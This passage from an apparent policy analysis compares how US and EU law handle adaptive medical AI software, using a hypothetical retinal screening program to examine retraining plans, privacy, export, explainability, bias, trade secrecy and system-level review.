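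MedTech Europe (2026), a trade association, supports moving medical devices to Section B, arguing that putting AI requirements into device law would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping standards high. The European Parliament voted for the move on March 26, 2026, as part of the law that became Regulation 2026/1744. But the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, found no support among them for "such a radical change". The final text moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A.

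The case for keeping medical devices under the AI Act's requirements is that device law was not written with AI in mind. The preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 lists bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency among the risks the AI Act addresses, and describes the Act's requirements as complementing product law without duplicating it. That is too optimistic, because the same regulation requires the Commission to look for duplication and limit it. But this requirement also weakens the argument for a wholesale exemption, since the Commission can now remove an overlapping duty and keep the rest.

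Team-NB thinks the choice of section matters less than either side suggests. Makers face a single assessment in either case, and the AI requirements would have moved into the MDR's own list of safety requirements instead of disappearing. But somebody has to make that transfer, and it takes time. Stephen Gilbert, who studies device regulation, told Medical Device Network that he welcomed the idea, with the "major caveat" that it was unclear when or whether it would happen. Medical devices would need a deadline similar to the one for machinery, where legislators ordered the Commission to have replacement rules in application by August 2, 2028, to avoid a gap.

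If medical devices moved to Section B, makers of adaptive software would also lose the exemption for planned changes in Article 43(4), unless the revised MDR contained its own. Article 43(4) is not among the few provisions that apply to Section B products.

Parliament's public health committee has approved most of the Commission's proposed reform, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council must also agree, and it rejected the same move to Section B in April. If the two institutions agree on Section B before August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply directly to medical devices.

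### The retinal program under European rules

Change (a), retraining version A of the retinal program on more images from the same camera, may affect its performance, so today the maker has to tell its notified body. An addendum to the certificate will often be enough. From August 2028, the maker could include a plan for the retraining in its first assessment, with a minimum sensitivity of 88%. If the notified body accepts the MDCG's interpretation, the maker could then release later versions that fit the plan without a new assessment. Version B would fall outside the plan because its sensitivity is 80%.

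That works for a new product. If version A is already on sale in 2028 under the MDR alone, nobody has assessed a plan for it under the AI Act. Its maker can leave it as it is, or make a significant change and go through the full assessment with a plan. It is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change of design.

Change (b), adding a new camera, is similar. The maker could name the camera in advance and commit to meeting the same minimum on its images. Without a plan, the notified body would probably want test results for that camera but would not have to reassess the rest of the file.

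European law is clearest on change (c), selling the program for home use. A device's intended purpose depends partly on its label, instructions and advertising, so the maker can change it without altering any code. Home users also need different instructions. Hogan Lovells expects Article 43(4) to exclude substantial changes of intended use, so that article is unlikely to help, and the maker should expect a new assessment.

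The AI Act accommodates change (d), in which each clinic's copy learns from its own patients, because Article 43(4) expressly covers systems that continue to learn after sale. The obstacle is the MDR's reporting rule. If 200 clinics each had a copy that updated once a week, and every update might affect performance, the maker would have to send its notified body 10,400 notifications a year. No notified body could review that many, so the product is workable only if the plan covers the learning process as a whole. The plan would also have to explain how the maker tests each copy, which is as hard at a small clinic in Europe as in the United States.

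### The American and European systems compared

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the device | The FDA, a government agency | A notified body that the maker chooses, except for most class I devices |
| What counts as a new product | For a 510(k) device, a change that could add a risk of significant harm or significantly affects clinical performance needs a new submission | The maker reports any change that may affect safety or performance, and the notified body chooses between an addendum and a new assessment |
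| Can changes be approved in advance? | Yes, under a 2022 statute | From August 2028 under the AI Act; the MDR has no such exemption, though non-binding guidance would extend the AI Act's |
| What is monitored after sale | Reported malfunctions and injuries, plus performance where an authorised plan provides for it | Makers must collect and evaluate experience from use, and report serious incidents |

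Lee and colleagues contrast American agility with European accountability. They trace the difference to legal tradition, as American common law adjusts step by step while European civil law sets out duties in advance. In their account, the American system lets models improve quickly but finds some problems only after sale, while the European system is more predictable but may leave outdated models in use.

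The second half of that account is persuasive, and the grace period gives makers another reason to keep old models on the market. The explanation from legal tradition is weaker. The American power to approve changes in advance comes from a statute, and makers must specify those changes before sale, which is what a civil-law system is supposed to demand. In Europe, two court rulings did much to define the scope of device law, while the treatment of planned changes depends on non-binding guidance and the judgment of individual notified bodies.

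The flexibility of the American system is also easy to overstate. Few manufacturers had a change control plan in the first years. The American products that can change most freely are the exempt decision-support programs, and their freedom has little to do with monitoring or advance approval of updates.

Accountability describes Europe better, particularly after a sale. European makers must gather evidence about their devices in use even if nobody reports an injury. Active follow-up is more likely than the FDA's incident reports to find patients whom the retinal program wrongly cleared, but only if the maker pays for someone to examine a sample of the patients it cleared. Lee and colleagues also point to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which lets courts presume that a product was defective in some circumstances, such as when a maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. The directive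 applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

But much of this accountability is not yet in force. The AI Act's duties on data, logging and human oversight won't apply to medical devices for another 20 months, and COM(2025) 1023 could remove most of them before then. For a maker that wants to retrain its software every few months, the practical difference in 2026 is narrower than either label suggests. The FDA has an explicit statutory power to authorise a retraining plan, while a European notified body that does the same takes a legal risk.

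## Privacy, export, explanation, bias and secrecy

A manufacturer with permission to retrain its software still needs patient data, and other laws govern those data. Data privacy is the first of six wider concerns that Minssen and colleagues raise. They have discussed most of these concerns at greater length in separate works.

### Data privacy

Privacy rules determine who may use patients' records to train, test and monitor medical software, and on what terms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing health data but makes exceptions, including one for scientific research with suitable safeguards. Under that exception, a company may be able to reuse records for a new purpose without going back to the patients for consent.

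Meszaros, Corrales Compagnucci and Minssen (2022), in *The Interaction of the Medical Device Regulation and the GDPR*, complain that the research exception varies too much between countries. The GDPR's preamble describes research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, but the preamble is not binding. Germany and Finland don't define the term in their laws. Austria refers to an OECD manual on research statistics, which uses the term without defining it. The Irish committee that applies the exemption is much stricter than its British counterpart. A maker might therefore reuse retinal photographs freely in one country and need consent for the same photographs in another. Meszaros and colleagues expect makers to seek out lenient countries, and they worry that the barriers elsewhere will leave datasets less diverse.

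Anonymising patient records is only a partial solution. To find the diseased eyes that the hypothetical retinal program cleared, its maker has to match each photograph with a diagnosis made perhaps years later, which is impossible if the photographs are truly anonymous. Replacing names with codes keeps the link, but the GDPR still treats coded records as personal data. Notified bodies have a similar problem when they review foreign training data. American or Japanese law may prevent the maker from sharing the records, and an anonymised copy may not be enough for a thorough review.

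Public discomfort with how health data is used is a good reason not to loosen privacy rules very far. The Royal Free Hospital in London gave Google DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients, without their consent, for an app that monitored acute kidney injury, and the public reacted with hostility. *Machine learning in medicine* (Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen, 2018) cites a survey in which 63% of British adults were uncomfortable with the use of personal data to improve healthcare. If enough of those people opt out, the remaining data may be less representative.

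Meszaros and colleagues suggest weighing privacy against the risk class of the device. Privacy might often take priority for a class I smartwatch, while safety might outweigh it for a class III device. This makes sense for weighing the benefit, but a psychiatric record is equally sensitive whichever device it helps to train.

American privacy law has a different gap. Vayena and colleagues explain that the federal health privacy statute, HIPAA, covers patient records held by healthcare organisations but not data from a life insurer or a blood glucose app. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, should make access to health data more uniform. It will let researchers and companies apply to national bodies for the data, including to train algorithms. Most of its rules on such reuse are due to apply from March 2029.

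### Exportation

The exportation problem arises when a maker sells software authorised in a rich country to clinics in a poorer one, where the regulator may have little capacity to check it. HealthManagement (2023), a trade magazine, reports that many low- and lower-middle-income countries lack the resources, awareness and commitment to regulate devices. Some rely on FDA or European clearance instead.

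Relying on a foreign clearance saves money, but the evidence behind it may have little bearing on local patients. The clearance also becomes less reliable over time. Suppose a country accepts the FDA's authorisation of version A of the retinal program, and the maker then releases retrained versions under its American change plan. Each new version may have met the minimum sensitivity of 88% only on American photographs, and the importing country may not know that the software has changed.

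Requiring full local review could easily do more harm than good. Price (2019), in *Medical AI and Contextual Bias*, warns against the "nirvana fallacy", which compares an imperfect product with an ideal one instead of with the care patients get now. Where nobody examines diabetics' eyes, a program that catches 90 of every 100 diseased patients is a large improvement. Local testing is a reasonable compromise because it takes far less work than repeating a whole approval. Price cites a study in Zambia that validated a retinal screening model trained on diabetic patients from Singapore.

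Neither American nor European device law requires makers to prove that their software works in the countries they export to. The AI Act won't change this, since it covers systems sold or used in the EU. Importing countries have to set their own conditions, and those that most need them are often the least able to enforce them.

### Explanation

Patients, clinicians and regulators need to know different things about a program. A patient mainly needs to know that software contributed to the decision, how often the software is wrong, and whether a person checked the result. Vayena and colleagues think how much to tell patients about fully automated decisions may depend on the risk of the procedure. They also argue that doctors need to learn the software's general logic from its developers to inform patients properly. The PHG Foundation (2023), a British health policy group, concludes that the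 GDPR's duties, taken together, may require explanations of both the model as a whole and individual decisions.

The clinician's more immediate need is to know when to distrust the output. A regulator needs to know how the maker built the program and why. *Explainable machine learning practices* recommends that developers document and justify their technical choices, because these depend on value judgments. For example, the choice between versions A and B of the retinal program depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

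Explaining a single output is much harder. *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short decision tree. An "explainable" model remains a black box, and its explanation comes from a second algorithm trained to imitate its outputs, often only for cases close to the one in question. The second algorithm might list the features, or colour the parts of an image, that seemed to matter most.

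The second algorithm cannot imitate the black box perfectly, or the black box would be unnecessary. Suppose the second algorithm is a simple rule that agrees with version A on 950 of 1,000 patients. Version A is wrong about 100 of the 1,000, so all 50 disagreements could be among those errors. The explanation would then fail in half of the cases where a doctor most needs it, and the doctor could not tell from the screen which ones.

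Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, that a plausible story can make doctors overconfident, and that an investigator who relies on the imitation may misidentify the source of an error. If regulators required explanations, makers would also have to avoid models that are hard to imitate, which could make image-reading software less accurate. Babic and colleagues would prefer more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing how the trials worked, because they trust the people who reviewed the trials.

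Babic and colleagues make an important exception to their argument when a program ranks patients for a limited number of dialysis machines. They would then use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients competing for treatment are owed a procedure whose reasons are known in advance.

*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) accepts that users misread explanations and favour those that confirm their beliefs, but argues that this is a reason to improve interfaces and training. This is a fair answer to the point about overconfidence, but it does less to address the imitation's errors, since no amount of training would enable a doctor to tell which explanation is false.

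Experience from one hospital system supports Babic and colleagues. According to *From Sentiment to Signal*, clinicians who used a deep-learning program for sepsis came to trust it because they had seen that it was accurate, and explanations of the model contributed little to their trust. But sepsis develops quickly, so these clinicians could learn from the outcomes, which clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease can seldom do.

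Cohen co-wrote both the 2018 paper, which asks developers to explain a program's general logic, and the 2021 critique. The two are compatible if the general logic means how the maker trained and tested the program. The FDA asks for roughly that in its guidance on decision support, and it has authorised many black-box devices. From August 2028, the AI Act will require medical AI in its high-risk class to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Adding untested heat maps would be a poor way for makers to meet this duty.

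### Training set bias

Training set bias is error that occurs when the training data do not represent the patients on whom clinics use the software. Vayena and colleagues describe two common forms. The records may be wrong about a group, as when doctors overdiagnosed schizophrenia in African Americans. The data may also include too few members of a group, so that a program trained mostly on older white men makes poor predictions for younger black women. Choosing the wrong thing to predict can have a similar effect. Price cites a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' risk from their healthcare costs, even though hospitals and insurers spent less on black patients than on comparable white patients.

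A program's overall sensitivity can hide a serious failure in a minority group. Suppose 10 of the 100 diseased patients in the test of version A belong to a minority, and the program catches 6 of them along with 84 of the other 90. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but its sensitivity in the minority is only 60%. Even a maker that looks for this difference will struggle to measure it, because with only 10 minority patients the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A useful test needs more minority patients than a random sample would contain.

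Few makers publish enough for anyone to check their devices for bias. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a September 2025 study of 691 devices, found no demographic information about the study population for 95.5% of them and no assessment of bias for 91.3%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that 15.5% of the public summaries, about 26, reported race or ethnicity. Reporting seems to be improving, though the two studies did not measure quite the same thing.

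Demographic reporting is little better for products sold in Europe. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* identified 36 programs that analyze eye images, 35 of them approved in the EU. The published evaluations of these programs covered 192 datasets and recorded age for 52% of them, sex for 51% and ethnicity for 21%.

A public summary may omit information the regulator saw, as *Benefit-Risk Reporting* acknowledges, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software usually has only the public documents. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology products, concludes that this missing information holds up work on bias before any statistical method can help.

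Privacy law makes bias harder to remedy, because a maker must record patients' ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, and the GDPR also treats ethnicity as sensitive. From August 2028, the AI Act will require representative data. American law does not require makers to publish the makeup of their test populations.

### Contextual bias

A program can give bad advice even if the patients it was trained on perfectly matched the patients it now serves. Price calls this contextual bias. His example is Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York. Giving a patient a powerful mix of chemotherapy drugs with potentially fatal side effects may make sense there, because specialist nurses can step in if something goes wrong. A milder treatment may be better at a community hospital without those nurses. Software trained only at Sloan Kettering would recommend the powerful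 mix in both places, because its training data include no record of what happens without the nurses.

More representative patient data would not fix this, because the difference is in the hospital. The retinal program shows the same effect. Version A flags 180 of 1,000 patients, 90 of whom are diseased, while version B flags 125, of whom 80 are diseased. In a city with plenty of eye specialists, A finds 10 more cases than B. But if a rural district had the same patients and camera, its only specialist might be able to see just 60 of the people flagged. If the clinic picked those 60 at random, the specialist would find about 30 diseased patients with A and about 38 with B. The change plan's minimum sensitivity of 88% would have kept B out of the rural district, where it would have found more cases than A.

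Price accepts that doctors bring a similar bias to medicine, since they also train in well-equipped hospitals and then work elsewhere, but thinks that software makes the problem worse in two ways. People expect software to tailor its advice to local conditions, which it cannot do without local data. Its opacity also hides the failure, whereas a doctor who moves to a rural hospital will notice that there are no oncology nurses.

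Price rejects relying on doctors to overrule bad advice, because the places that stand to gain most from the software often have no suitable doctor. He also rejects labels that restrict the program to hospitals like the one where the maker trained it, because users would probably ignore them, and if users obeyed them, poorer hospitals would lose the benefit. He recommends public investment in data from a wider range of hospitals, and would require makers to show that their products work across different settings.

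In 2019 Price could not point to any case in which contextual bias had caused harm, and few products then recommended treatments. The mechanism is still convincing. The AI Act will come closest to addressing it, by requiring data that reflect the setting where the maker intends the system to be used. The FDA can ask for evidence from several sites, but no general American rule requires that evidence to include an understaffed site.

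### Trade secrecy

Outsiders who want to check a program for either kind of bias need information that its maker may regard as a trade secret. Rai, Sharma and Silcox, in *Accountability, Secrecy, and Innovation in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software*, interviewed people at companies that develop such software and at healthcare institutions that adopt it. Developers regarded secrecy about their training data and the details of the trained model as central to their competitive advantage, and neither the FDA nor the institutions were asking for those details.

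Makers have an incentive to keep their datasets secret because medical images are expensive to collect and label, but a finished dataset is cheap to copy. A patent would protect a maker even after disclosure, but two US Supreme Court decisions, in 2012 and 2014, cast doubt on patents for diagnostic methods and software. Trade secret law protects only what competitors cannot lawfully work out from the product, so it suits a complicated model running on the maker's own servers. Rai and colleagues note that makers who want to withhold data for commercial reasons can also cite privacy as a more respectable reason.

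Secrecy is particularly harmful here because machine learning finds patterns that nobody expected. Price and Rai (2021) argue that such results need close scrutiny to separate real discoveries from misleading correlations. For instance, one model classed asthmatics with pneumonia as low risk, and people saw the danger only because they could inspect the model and knew some medicine.

Rai and colleagues propose a compromise in which makers and the FDA would publish summaries of the training data and process, and the FDA would have a procedure for demanding full details in confidence. For riskier products, the FDA and hospitals would also ask for tests on completely independent data. Some hospitals had been willing to accept tests on data the maker had set aside from the original dataset. If all the photographs came from one clinic, the set-aside data would share that clinic's peculiarities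 with the training data.

Publishing the summaries would do manufacturers little harm, because a rival that learns how many of the training patients were over 75 still doesn't have their photographs. Yet *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that the public documents omitted the size of the training sample for 53.3% of devices and the study design for 46.7%. Of the 36 eye programs in the scoping review, 7 had no published evidence of performance, and only 49 of the 131 studies of the others were independent of the manufacturer.

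European law currently requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a retinal program in class IIa or IIb doesn't need one. From August 2028, the AI Act should give notified bodies, but not independent researchers, access to training data and, in some cases, to the model itself. This resembles the confidential procedure Rai and colleagues want for the FDA. Meszaros and colleagues doubt that every notified body has the expertise to use this access.

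### Reviewing the software together with its users

Even complete disclosure would not show what happens when busy people use the program. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should assess the whole system, including the staff who enter the data, the doctors who respond to the output and the insurers who decide what to pay for. They cite computer-aided reading of mammograms, which US government health insurance programs encouraged financially in the early 2000s. A later study found that doctors performed no better with it, and in some ways worse.

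An update that looks like a clear improvement can fail in the same way. In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA imagined a program that warns when a patient is about to become unstable, and a new version that warns 15 minutes earlier with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Gerke and colleagues point out that if the alarm sounds long before anything visibly happens, staff may start to doubt it and stop responding. Insurers can also change how a program works in practice. A doctor who is formally free to overrule the program will seldom do so if the insurer pays only for what the program recommends.

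A full system review might require a separate authorisation for each hospital, taking account of its staffing, training, insurers and local liability law. Gerke and colleagues compare this with Britain's fertility regulator, which licenses individual clinics for certain techniques and also approves each patient's treatment. The authorisation would be provisional, because the workplace can change even if the software doesn't. A retinal program used in 200 clinics would need 200 authorisations, and retraining it four times a year could require another 800 reviews annually, even if every clinic ran identical code.

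Gerke and colleagues accept that this is not feasible. Regulators lack the money and expertise, the FDA traditionally does not regulate the practice of medicine, and the burden might discourage innovation. They suggest starting with compulsory training programs, inspections, fuller studies of how staff respond to the output, and trials in the settings where clinics will use the product. The FDA had already required training in taking good images for IDx-DR.

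Makers have rarely produced that kind of evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI devices approved by August 2024, in which 24% had undergone no clinical performance study. Only 8% of the studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 2% were randomized trials. The same article reports that devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, though the missing studies may not be the cause, since those devices could differ in other ways. Among the 131 studies of eye programs, only 11 tested the effect of using the software in care.

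There is even less information about how products perform after sale. *The illusion of safety* reports that it is hard to see how makers monitor their products or whether the monitoring works. A change control plan can include monitoring duties, but only 16.7% of the devices the FDA authorised in 2024 reported having such a plan.

Software for home use would need an even wider review. Babic and colleagues, in their 2021 article on consumer products, want regulators to study how people use these apps and to count the social costs. At the rates in the earlier home-use example, if a million people used the app, 98,000 healthy people would be sent for eye examinations.

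A regulator could keep the cost down by matching the evidence it requires to the type of change. Retraining the retinal program on more images from the same camera doesn't change the screen or the clinic's routine, so a test on stored photographs may be enough. An alarm that sounds 15 minutes earlier changes what the staff experience, so its maker should have to try it on a few wards, including one short of nurses.
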